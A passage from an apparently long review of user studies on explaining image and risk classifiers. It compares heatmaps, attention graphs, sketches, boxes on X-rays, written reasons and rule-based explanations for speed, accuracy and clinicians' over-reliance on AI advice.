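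Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers (about 8.5 photos out of 14), compared with 55.1 per cent (about 7.7 photos) for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The heatmaps did not make participants more confident. Bar charts of the network's scores for its ten most likely labels had no significant effect on accuracy.

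Most participants overestimated the network's accuracy. They expected it to be right in 67 per cent of cases, but the researchers had chosen photos on which it was right only 43 per cent of the time. When the network missed an animal or reported one that wasn't there, participants predicted its answer correctly less than half the time.

The heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants were asked which features the network responded to, 84 per cent of the features named by those with heatmaps were parts that a heatmap can mark, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. The share was 55 per cent for those without heatmaps, who mentioned the background or colours more often. This may partly explain why the benefit was so small. A photo's contrast or lighting can also affect the network's answer, but a heatmap can't show this because such properties don't belong to any one place.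 Heatmaps for animals that the network had missed were even less useful because they were nearly blank.

### Several regions linked by arrows

A heatmap also gives no indication of which regions the network needs together and which are enough on their own. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, designed a different display for this, the structured attention graph, which consists of linked nodes. The software creates it in four steps:

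1. It divides the photo into 49 squares.
2. It searches for small sets of squares that are sufficient, which means that the network keeps at least 90 per cent of its original confidence when everything else is hidden.
3. It selects three of these sets that overlap as little as possible and draws each as a node.
4. It removes one square at a time and draws each result as a further node, linked to the one above and labelled with the network's new confidence.

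A large drop from one node to the next means that the missing square was important in that combination. In one example, a network mistook a photo of a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence. Its confidence was more than 83 per cent when only the fence and its reflection were visible, but 52 per cent with the fence alone. A heatmap could colour both regions, but it couldn't show how much the reflection added to the network's confidence.

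Such alternatives are common. Shitole and colleagues found that ten squares or fewer, about a fifth of the image, were enough for roughly 80 per cent of a large collection of photos. On average, each photo had about two sufficient sets with no squares in common.

In a test of the display, 60 students answered ten questions each. Every question showed a photo and two copies with different parts hidden, and the student had to choose the copy that the network would recognise more confidently. Each student answered first without an explanation and then with one. A third of the students saw graphs, and the rest saw one of two types of heatmap.

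| | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| Heatmap (I-GOS) | 5.4 |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but students with heatmaps were equally confident either way.

People with graphs gave better answers, but according to Li they needed about 70 per cent longer than people with heatmaps, who took about as long as people with no explanation. The heatmaps did not help with this task.

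In the labelling experiments, answers from people using heatmaps were right 54 per cent of the time and carried about 0.005 bits each, compared with 86 per cent and about 0.42 bits for people using graphs. The graph users took longer but still transferred roughly 50 times as much information per second, mainly because the heatmap users were close to guessing.

The task favoured the graphs because students had to predict what would happen when parts of a photo were hidden, and the graphs, unlike the heatmaps, showed the results for similar cases. Li also says that the test focused on photos with several sufficient sets, where a single heatmap is most likely to mislead. The difference between graphs and heatmaps is therefore largely in the information they give.

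Changes made to the graphs during development provide better evidence about presentation. With an early version, people took 140 per cent longer than with no visualisation, and their answers didn't improve. They spent much of that time comparing the squares in the question with those in the graph. The team then added interactive arrows that pointed to the nodes most similar to the question. According to Li, the arrows cut response times by 30 per cent and raised accuracy from 66 to 86 per cent. It is unclear whether the version that scored 66 per cent was the early one, because Shitole and colleagues found that even graphs without the arrows led to significantly better answers than heatmaps.

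The arrows saved people the work of finding the relevant part of the graph but added no new facts about the network. Larkin and Simon expected a good diagram to save this kind of work.

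## Heatmaps and sketches shown for a fraction of a second

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, built software that explains an image classifier's prediction with a line sketch, which they expected people to take in faster than a heatmap. To test this, they limited how long people saw each picture, to as little as 33 milliseconds, instead of measuring response time. People did take in the sketches faster, but the test was about recognising facial expressions, so it is much weaker evidence about whether they understood the classifier.

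### From heatmaps to a sketch

Where a heatmap of a face would only mark the mouth, the new software, also called SketchXplain, draws its shape. It starts with a network that sorts photos of faces into six expressions: surprised, happy, neutral, sad, disgusted and angry. This network first predicts which facial movements are present, such as "cheek raiser" or "jaw drop", and then uses them to predict the expression. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. The software turns the result into a sketch in five steps:

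1. It makes a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each facial movement and calculates how strongly each movement affected the predicted expression.
2. It adds the heatmaps together, giving more weight to the movements that mattered more, and sets negative totals to zero.
3. A second, ready-made network turns the photo into a detailed line drawing, and the software fades the lines wherever the combined heatmap is weak.
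4. The software places 24 short curves, mostly where strong lines remain.
5. It adjusts the curves 1,000 times, which takes about ten seconds, and makes the less important ones paler.

In the last step, the software tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L = -\cos(z_{\text{sketch}}, z_{\text{photo}}) - 0.1\,\cos(z_{\text{sketch}}, z_{\text{label}}) + 0.01\,\kappa$$

Each *z* is a list of numbers that a third network, CLIP, computes for a picture or a word. CLIP computes similar lists for pictures and words with similar meanings, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. The last term, κ, is larger for strokes that bend sharply. The software therefore makes the sketch smoother, more like the photo and, to a lesser degree, closer in meaning to the word for the predicted expression, such as "happy". It leaves out the word for the last 30 per cent of the adjustments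 to bring out finer details.

A dark stroke at the corner of the mouth means the classifier's heatmap was strong there, but its shape comes mostly from the line-drawing network and CLIP, which play no part in the prediction. Like a Grad-CAM heatmap, the sketch also leaves out evidence against the prediction. If the classifier mistakes a sad face for a happy one, the software adjusts the sketch towards "happy", which could make the mistake look better supported than it is.

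Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch is a rationalisation, meaning a plausible account that draws on more than the original model. They don't claim that it traces the model's internal workings, but their conclusion says the sketches explain predictions "faithfully".

### What people saw in 33 milliseconds

Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen, followed by random lines for a tenth of a second. The picture then appeared for 33, 67, 100, 133 or 167 milliseconds, and more random lines replaced it to stop people from seeing an afterimage. Participants picked three facial movements they had seen and one of the six expressions. A pilot study with 80 people had also tried exposures of up to half a second, but the results didn't differ significantly among exposures of 167 milliseconds or longer.

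The researchers recruited 466 people through Prolific, and 176 of them passed a screening test that required them to match expressions to photos, recognise facial movements, and read a heatmap and a sketch correctly. The results therefore describe people who could already read the displays. Each person who passed completed 72 trials, using photos balanced for expression, gender and ethnicity. If the trials were evenly spread, there were about 420 answers for each combination of picture type and exposure time.

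| Type of picture | What it contains | Uses the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | The whole face | No |
| Outline | Lines traced around the main facial features | No |
| CLIPasso sketch | 24 strokes fitted to resemble the photo | No |
| Heatmap | Blurred patches without the face | Yes |
| Salient photo | The photo with less important regions masked | Yes |
| SketchXplain sketch | 24 strokes chosen with the help of heatmaps | Yes |

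When images were shown for 33 milliseconds, people named the classifier's predicted expression significantly more often with outlines and SketchXplain sketches than with photos. People who saw a photo that briefly tended to answer "neutral" whatever the expression. With longer exposures, photos did best of the six image types. CLIPasso sketches did worse than SketchXplain's despite having the same number of strokes, so which lines the software draws seems to matter.

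Longer exposure improved people's answers for every type of picture except the heatmap, which did worst. People who saw only the heatmap mostly answered "neutral" at every exposure time. Since the six expressions were equally common, always answering "neutral" would be right one time in six, the same as guessing.

The researchers also calculated concept recall, the share of the facial movements predicted by the classifier that a person picked:

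$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{predicted movements picked}}{\text{all predicted movements}}$$

At exposures above 33 milliseconds, recall was higher with SketchXplain sketches than with any other picture except the photo. Outlines led to lower recall for movements of the lower face, perhaps because they show little more than whether the mouth is open or closed. Recall was lower still with CLIPasso sketches and lowest with heatmaps. Recall with salient photos improved with longer exposure but remained lower than with SketchXplain. All of these differences were significant (p < .0001).

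However, recall is a doubtful measure of what people saw, because the question page included a table of typical movements for each expression. Someone who noticed only that a face looked happy could find "cheek raiser" and "lip corner puller" in the table and pick both.

The limit of three answers also distorts the scores. The table lists four movements for surprise: three around the eyes and brows, and one "jaw drop". A person who saw all four and picked "jaw drop" and two others would score 100 per cent for the lower face but 67 per cent for the upper face. Anger has the same split. This may partly explain why recall was better for the lower face than for the upper face.

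The classifier was also not very good at recognising the movements, with F1 scores that ranged from 0.44 to 0.89 and averaged 0.60. A person who correctly spotted a movement it had missed got no credit.

### A heatmap without its photo

Without the photo underneath, a heatmap can highlight the mouth but doesn't show whether it belongs to a smile, a pout or a dropped jaw, so viewers couldn't tell these apart even with unlimited time. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the heatmap and the sketch are not informationally equivalent, so the heatmap's poor result isn't evidence that people read heatmaps slowly.

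Zhang and colleagues left out the photo because people could have read the expression from the face. The salient photo is a fairer comparison because it shows both where the heatmap was strong and what the photo showed there. People named expressions better with the salient photo than with the heatmap alone, but they still tended to answer "neutral" at exposures of up to 133 milliseconds.

The researchers think the salient photo has an unfair advantage because it reveals part of the input. It also has a disadvantage, because it hides the rest of the face, which an ordinary heatmap leaves visible. The timed experiment didn't include a transparent heatmap over a complete photo, so it can't show how quickly people read the usual display.

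In a separate study, 19 people aged 19 to 25 looked at the same types of picture without a time limit and described their thoughts. They generally found heatmaps shown without the photo unhelpful. Some liked the salient photo because they could compare their own reasoning with the marked regions. One said, "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted by the AI." As with the heatmaps of dog breeds, this reassurance could easily lead people to rely too much on the AI.

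SketchXplain's sketches drew attention to details such as wrinkles around the nose, which one participant hadn't noticed before. Others found the paler lines distracting or couldn't tell where the person was looking.

### Drawings are quick to read without any AI

The idea for the timed experiment came from psychology. In *Iconic faces are not real faces*, Kendall, Raffaelli and colleagues (2016) briefly showed students photos, cartoon faces and high-contrast tracings of photos, and asked which of four expressions they had seen. The study did not involve explaining an AI. The table gives the average share of correct answers across the four expressions. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

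| Exposure | Photo | Traced photo | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 27% | 51% | 84% |
| 33 ms | 42% | 69% | 92% |
| 50 ms | 59% | 75% | 94% |
| 67 ms | 70% | 77% | 95% |

The study also included lower-contrast versions of the drawings, and people did better when a drawing had fewer details and when it had more contrast. In a second experiment, the faces stayed on the screen for half a second. People then identified the expression about equally well from photos and tracings (94 and 93 per cent correct). They still did better with cartoons, getting 98 per cent correct and answering about 0.2 seconds faster. Kendall and colleagues caution that the cartoons were less varied than real faces, which may have made them easier to recognise.

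A SketchXplain sketch resembles the tracings more than the cartoons. One would therefore expect almost any clean drawing of a face to have a similar advantage over the photo at 33 milliseconds, whether or not the drawing explains a prediction.

The outlines are more direct evidence for this. The software traced them from the positions of facial features without using the classifier, so they would look the same if somebody replaced all the classifier's weights with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an explanation method which gives the same output after such a change explains nothing about the model. The outlines fail this test, yet people recognised expressions better from outlines than from photos when the images were shown for 33 milliseconds.

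SketchXplain's sketches should change if the weights change, because the heatmaps would, but it is unclear by how much. Zhang and colleagues' automated checks don't measure this. They used CLIP, which had also guided the drawing, to measure how well each sketch matched the predicted expression and facial movements. A second network gave similar results, but both checks measure whether a sketch looks right, not whether the classifier used what it shows.

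### Recognising a face and understanding a classifier

Zhang and colleagues asked people to name the expression the picture conveyed. They note that this differs from asking what the classifier would predict, although their appendix labels the measure "AI Simulatability". A person can recognise a smile in a sketch without knowing whether the classifier relied on the mouth, the eyes or something else.

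In an earlier experiment, Biessmann and Refiano limited how much of a picture people saw instead of how long they saw it. They had 62 people judge whether faces were happy or angry when only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest were visible. The share of visible pixels rose from 5 to 60 per cent over ten steps, and people could look for as long as they wanted.

With 6 per cent of the pixels visible, people answered "I don't know" about two-thirds of the time. With 60 per cent visible, everybody recognised the expression. But the classifier behind the masks could barely tell the two expressions apart. It was right for only about 59 per cent of the photos, slightly less than if it had called every face happy.

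*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar task with tighter time limits. Participants saw the most informative parts of a photo for 400 milliseconds and had 650 milliseconds to indicate whether it contained an animal. The right answer again depended on the photo, not on a classifier's prediction.

Asking people to predict a classifier's answers, as Alqaraawi and colleagues did, tests understanding better. In an experiment in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants chose which of two labels an AI had given an image, with or without a heatmap. If the AI had mislabelled the image, recognising what was in it could lead to the wrong choice. The researchers excluded people with heatmaps who finished in under five minutes, an average of less than 3.4 seconds per image, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted quick impressions.

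The sketches also need testing for faithfulness, that is, whether they show what the classifier actually used. Suppose a sketch of a surprised face emphasises the raised eyebrows. Researchers could edit the photo to lower the eyebrows and run the classifier again. If its confidence that the face was surprised didn't drop, the sketch probably emphasised the wrong feature. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) draws on tests of this kind for explanations based on the same facial movements.

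The experiment also didn't compare pictures with either technical or plain wording. Zhang and colleagues expect sketches to be more intuitive than a written list of movements, because people take in images faster than language and few laypeople know terms such as "lip corner depressor". This is plausible for technical terms, but a plain description such as "the corners of the mouth turn down" is much easier to understand.

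### Sketches of skin lesions

Faces suit sketches well because people learn to read them from childhood, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the software on photos of skin lesions, with a classifier that separated melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths. Instead of facial movements, it used four warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter. The dataset had no labels for these signs, so the researchers estimated them with simple image measurements. For asymmetry, they reflected the lesion's shape across its axes and measured how much didn't overlap.

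Ten people without medical training received a short tutorial and then judged 15 to 20 lesions each. This time, the heatmaps and drawings appeared on top of the photos, which is closer to normal use. The researchers set no time limit because people would have needed too much training to recognise the warning signs in a brief exposure.

Participants found heatmaps and salient photos less helpful than line drawings, mainly because their blurred edges hid the lesion's border. The grey mask on the salient photo made one person see colour variation that wasn't there. Outlines were easy to follow but added little when the border was already visible. CLIPasso sometimes cut a lesion in half, which one participant took as a possible sign of asymmetry.

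SketchXplain's strokes fitted the lesions better, and participants used them to look for particular warning signs. One said, "the disconnected lines help me confirm border irregularity." But software that draws a limited number of separate strokes can also leave gaps around a smooth border, so the participant may have mistaken gaps in the drawing for irregularity in the lesion.

According to the paper's abstract, sketches better support diagnosis by laypeople. This conclusion is based on comments from ten participants, and the researchers don't report how many lesions people diagnosed correctly with each display. The speed advantage found with faces also did not clearly extend to lesions. One participant found the lines in both kinds of sketch more complex than a plain outline and said this "takes time to comprehend".

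In another small study, 15 people looked at sketches of dogs, other animals and vehicles, again without being timed. One participant said the sketches made an animal quicker to identify, while another found them too abstract because important lines were missing.

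## Marked regions and written reasons on chest X-rays

The people who judged skin lesions with SketchXplain's drawings had no medical training. Doctors know what to look for in an image and often have little time for each one, so an explanation they can read quickly should help them more. It could also do more harm, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis too readily may treat the wrong disease. Researchers have looked for both effects, most often with chest X-rays.

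### A box or a similar X-ray

Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students at Johns Hopkins University, led an experiment with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. About three-quarters were still in specialist training. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), presents the results as a warning about over-reliance.

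The physicians each diagnosed eight cases online. For each case, they read a short clinical history and examined the X-ray on their own before seeing advice from a supposed AI assistant, which they could accept, change or reject. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the important regions of the X-ray. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

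| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice, advice right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on the advice, advice wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Physicians shown boxes spent about 17 per cent less time on the advice. They were also clearly more accurate when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong was not statistically significant. Timing started only after the physicians had examined the X-ray, so these times reflect the reading of the explanation more closely than the response times in the labelling experiments do, though they still include any second look at the X-ray.

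The boxes saved time in some cases but not others. When the AI correctly identified a hiatus hernia, physicians averaged 19.9 seconds with boxes and 31.3 seconds with an example image. But they were slower with boxes on a normal X-ray, which has no abnormality to mark, and on one showing pulmonary oedema, where fluid can spread through much of the lungs. Boxes may help most when the evidence is in one place, although each of these averages comes from fewer than 100 answers.

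Across all eight cases, physicians got 75.7 per cent of diagnoses right with boxes and 70.7 per cent with example images. Someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have got 75 per cent right. No physicians worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether its advice helped or harmed them overall.

When the advice was right, the benefit of boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. Radiologists benefited only when the confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high. However, the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the more confident advice, so both the stated percentage and the tightness of the boxes may have affected the results.

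### How the experiment measured "simple trust"

The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure they called simple trust:

$$\text{simple trust} = \frac{\text{percentage alignment with the AI's advice}}{\text{seconds spent on the advice}}$$

Agreement counts as positive and disagreement as negative. If full agreement is 100 and full disagreement is −100, a physician who accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, one who accepts it after 20 seconds scores 5, and one who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10. A score near zero therefore means the physician was slow to accept or reject the advice.

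Simple trust was 1.32 points higher with boxes than with example images, a difference only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.048). It was higher with boxes both when the advice was right (by 1.37) and when it was wrong (by 1.32).

The researchers also describe simple trust as "reliance without verification", but the measure doesn't record whether anybody verified the advice. A physician who looks at the boxed area, recognises pneumonia and accepts the diagnosis within ten seconds gets the same score as one who accepts it without looking. Boxes should make checking faster because they show where to look.

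The score can also rise when physicians make the same decisions faster. Suppose eight of ten physicians accept a wrong diagnosis, two reject it, and each takes 20 seconds. Their average score is 3. If each takes 16 seconds instead, it rises to 3.75. In the experiment, accuracy on wrong advice was similar with both displays, so much of the difference in simple trust probably came from speed.

The warning about over-reliance still holds, but for both displays. Physicians given wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time with either one. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses also didn't differ significantly between the displays, so they may not have noticed that boxes affected their decisions.

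The study used no working AI. Three radiologists on the research team created the boxes and chose the example images to imitate a good system, although Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told RSNA that "the AI literally put a box around areas of pneumonia or other abnormalities." A real attribution method can mark irrelevant regions, such as the printed characters that Li found on chest X-rays, and physicians might then take longer or become suspicious.

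The experiment also didn't compare boxes with a written explanation. An example image gives the physician a second X-ray to examine, which could account for the extra four seconds.

### Heatmaps, written reasons or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared visual and written explanations generated by a real network. The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who could read chest X-rays. None were specialist radiologists, though some were training to be. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with the AI's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

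The AI's suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written reason for 20, and with both for the remaining 20. Participants saw the four conditions in random order. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI, but all four used the same image classifier. Its suggestions were right for 70 per cent of the X-rays in each condition.

The network had learned to write reasons by training on real radiology reports, in which doctors describe the location, size and severity of what they see and how certain they are. It predicted the finding first and then wrote a reason for it, so a wrong prediction could come with a fluent sentence in the style of an expert.

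| | No explanation | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per X-ray | 36.0 s | 39.6 s | 42.8 s | 43.1 s |
| Average preference rank (1 = best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |

People were 3.2 seconds faster with heatmaps than with text, but every kind of explanation slowed them down compared with no explanation. The heatmap comparison supports the claim that pictures are quicker than text, although the text could also describe what was in the marked region.

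Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. People with text alone also agreed with the AI more often overall, in 67.3 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions.

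Participants nevertheless liked the text and ranked heatmaps lower than having no explanation. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trusted the text too much because it sounded assertive or human.

When a heatmap was added to the text, people took only 0.3 seconds longer, which was not a significant difference, and were better at rejecting wrong suggestions. They may have used the heatmap to check the text. For example, if the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap marks the right shoulder, they can tell that something is wrong.

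### A correct explanation for a wrong answer

An AI can give the right answer with a poor explanation, or a wrong answer with an explanation that contains a lot of correct information. So that these combinations could be studied, three experienced radiologists rated the clinical correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. When the AI's answer was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to features of the X-ray that would be relevant to the suggested finding. The ratings don't measure whether the explanation reflected how the network reached its answer.

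Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gave four combinations.

| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave highly rated explanations, and participants tended to agree with it. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

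Explanations therefore helped when their quality matched that of the AI's answer, as in the convincing and revealing cases. In those cases, by the statistical model's estimates, people were right about 84 per cent of the time with both heatmaps and text, about 79 per cent with heatmaps alone, and about 77 per cent with text alone or no explanation. The combination's advantage in these cases remained after correction for multiple tests, but some of the study's other effects did not.

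In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Heatmaps combined with written reasons lowered it by 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In misleading cases, people given only written reasons were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong answer than people given no explanation. In confusing cases, they did better than people given heatmaps, because they tended to agree with the AI even when its written reason was poor.

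These results make it hard to say what a good explanation is. Doctors need one that looks convincing when the AI is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Making every explanation more clinically correct would hide some of the AI's mistakes, because doctors can sometimes spot a mistake from a flawed explanation. Developers also can't show only the helpful explanations, because they would need to know in advance when the AI is wrong.

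The two experiments made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether marking part of an X-ray encourages careless agreement. Prinster and Mahmood's team compared boxes with example images, while Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with text. Boxes could lead to quicker agreement than example images even if text leads to more agreement than heatmaps. The marks also differed in quality. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to look realistic, so even when the advice was wrong, fewer of the boxes were probably obviously misplaced than of the marks in the network's heatmaps.

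### Other timed studies of clinicians

Several recent studies found that doctors read scans faster with AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the average reading time fell from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. These studies compared reading with AI to reading without it, so the time saved could come from having the AI's answer, seeing where it found something, or both.

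In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had six ophthalmologists look for early signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photos of the retina. They reviewed one set of 60 photos without AI, another with the AI's answer and its confidence, and a third with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the regions with the strongest evidence of disease. This design can separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the AI's answer.

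The network produced these boxes, unlike those in Prinster and Mahmood's experiment. It divides the photo into small overlapping patches, scores the evidence in each and averages the scores to reach its answer. The boxes therefore mark the patches that contributed most. In a separate check, 96 per cent of the highlighted regions contained disease signs that ophthalmologists had marked.

According to Djoumessi and colleagues, the support with boxes reduced screening time by about a quarter and improved accuracy on difficult photos. This is encouraging evidence for marks that are accurate and faithful to the network. But three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper and had helped evaluate the network's boxes beforehand, so they probably understood them better than most doctors would.

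Faster searching doesn't necessarily make the whole task faster. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. The researchers again chose the boxes themselves, so that 80 per cent of those on X-rays with a lesion were correct and 80 per cent of healthy X-rays had none. When a box was correct, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but took 4.9 seconds longer to finish the X-ray. They looked at the lesion for longer and examined more of the lungs.

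All three radiologists were more accurate when the box was correct, but one of them almost always followed the boxes. On healthy X-rays with a false box, this radiologist's accuracy was 17 per cent, down from 58 per cent without boxes, while the other two still got at least 83 per cent right. The same radiologist was also by far the fastest, with or without boxes.

The radiologists always read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) used the opposite order. Three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then with them, and their reading time fell by about 25 per cent. In both studies, people were faster the second time they saw the images, so practice could explain some of the extra time taken with boxes in the X-ray study and some of the time saved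 with heatmaps in the CT study.

### Deeper explanations take more effort

Reading times don't measure how much effort an explanation takes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that looked for signs of effort in the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. They diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, first with the AI's answer alone and then with marked regions and text as well. The explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for melanomas and for harmless moles, from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. The dermatologists stopped to look at more points when the lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

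Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked radiologists about effort directly. Ten specialists with an average of 14.7 years' experience judged how far lung cancers had spread. They used PET-CT scans, which combine a picture of the body's anatomy with one of its activity. Each radiologist saw one case with each of three explanations:

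- a heatmap of the regions that influenced the AI's answer
- a plot of the general concepts the AI had learned
- a decision tree with all the steps of its reasoning

A consultant radiologist prepared the AI's answers and explanations, and each participant received one deliberately altered answer. The participating radiologists first judged the scan without the AI's answer, then saw the answer, then the explanation. They could change their minds after each step, but only one did so after seeing an explanation.

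Six radiologists liked the heatmap best. They found it easy to use because it was part of the scan and matched how they usually search for tumours. It let them check whether the AI had found the right spots, but it didn't show why the AI had assigned a particular stage. The decision tree did, and the radiologists trusted it most because it resembled their own reasoning. But it took more mental effort, and many felt that interpreting the tree or the plot wasn't worth the work.

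Several radiologists wanted to choose how much detail they saw, with a simple display for straightforward cases and a deeper explanation for difficult ones. This seems sensible, but the researchers didn't time anyone or use a workload questionnaire. They used a language model to analyse the interviews and checked its findings against quotations. They showed the explanations in order of increasing depth, so the radiologists always saw the heatmap first, when they were freshest.

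The radiologists disliked the plot of concepts most, partly because it was abstract. Yet it exposed a serious flaw in the simulated AI, which used a tumour's distance from the original cancer too simplistically. Participants often blamed such flaws on the explanation rather than on the AI.

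## Charts against words for explaining the same prediction

The heatmaps and written reasons in the X-ray experiment differed in content as well as form. A chart of attribution scores allows a fairer comparison, because a designer can state the number behind each bar in a sentence. Few researchers have made this comparison. The closest experiment, on cancer risk, has no reading times, and the experiments with reading times changed the content along with the form.

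### If-then rules against LIME weights

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) timed people using LIME weights and people using rules written in words, and those using the rules were faster. The paper may be the source of the claim about graphs.

An anchor is an if-then rule that is nearly always enough to settle a prediction, whatever the other features are. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one anchor was that people who have never married and have no capital gains or losses earn $50,000 or less. A rule *A* counts as an anchor for a case *x* if

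$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\bigr) \ge 0.95$$

where *f* is the model and *z* is a randomly altered copy of *x*. The software starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and tests the candidates on altered copies. If several rules pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most cases.

The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning. In two tasks, they predicted the answers of the income model and of a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. They looked at ten predictions without explanations, then received one explanation and later a second. After each step, they predicted the model's answers for ten new people. In the other two tasks, they predicted how a system would answer questions about an image. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't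 know". Each student used LIME weights for one model and one image, and anchors for the other model and the other image.

| Average seconds per prediction | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 29.8 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 35.7 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First image | 18.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second image | 13.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

People were faster with anchors than with LIME in all four tasks. On the income model, people with anchors were right every time they answered, compared with 68 per cent of the time with LIME. But they answered in only 43 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent with LIME. For every 100 cases, that makes about 43 right answers and no wrong ones with anchors, against 61 right and 28 wrong with LIME.

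Students can quickly answer "I don't know" when a rule plainly doesn't apply. A student who has the rule about people who never married can stop as soon as the next person turns out to be married. With LIME, the student has to find each feature's weight, add up the weights and judge whether the new person is similar enough for the weights to apply. Many participants said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. The time difference therefore probably comes from the work each explanation requires, and an anchor drawn as a diagram might have been just as fast.

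Extra work can also lead to better results. After a second explanation, people with LIME took 37.8 seconds per income prediction, longer than with no explanation, while people with anchors took 10.5 seconds. But 90 per cent of the LIME group's answers were now right, slightly more than the anchors group's 87 per cent, and the LIME group still answered more often.

Ribeiro and colleagues don't describe how the weights looked on participants' screens. The LIME software normally draws them as bars, but participants would have had to add up the weights in a plain table too. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that charts are slow to interpret, and no evidence that they are fast.

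### The same cancer risk as a chart and as a list

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Pálfi and colleagues (2024) explained the predictions of QCancer, a statistical tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Some readers got a chart and others got a text with the same numbers. In an earlier study led by Pálfi, a chart of feature weights had not increased family doctors' trust in the tool or their use of its advice, and the researchers suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand.

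One of the fictitious patients in the new study was Joyce Acorn, a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a loss of appetite. QCancer put her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9 per cent. The researchers explained such estimates with two methods. One was SHAP, with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex as the starting point instead of the average prediction. The other was occlusion, which changes one feature at a time to the healthy person's value and records the difference:

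$$\text{occlusion value of feature } i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

The table shows the six occlusion values that readers saw for Joyce, rounded to one decimal place. Subtracting each from 31.9 gives the risk in the last column.

| Joyce's value | Baseline value | Occlusion value | Risk after this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | No difficulty | +30.8 | 1.1% |
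| Age 65 | Age 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | No indigestion | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | Non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | No loss of appetite | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

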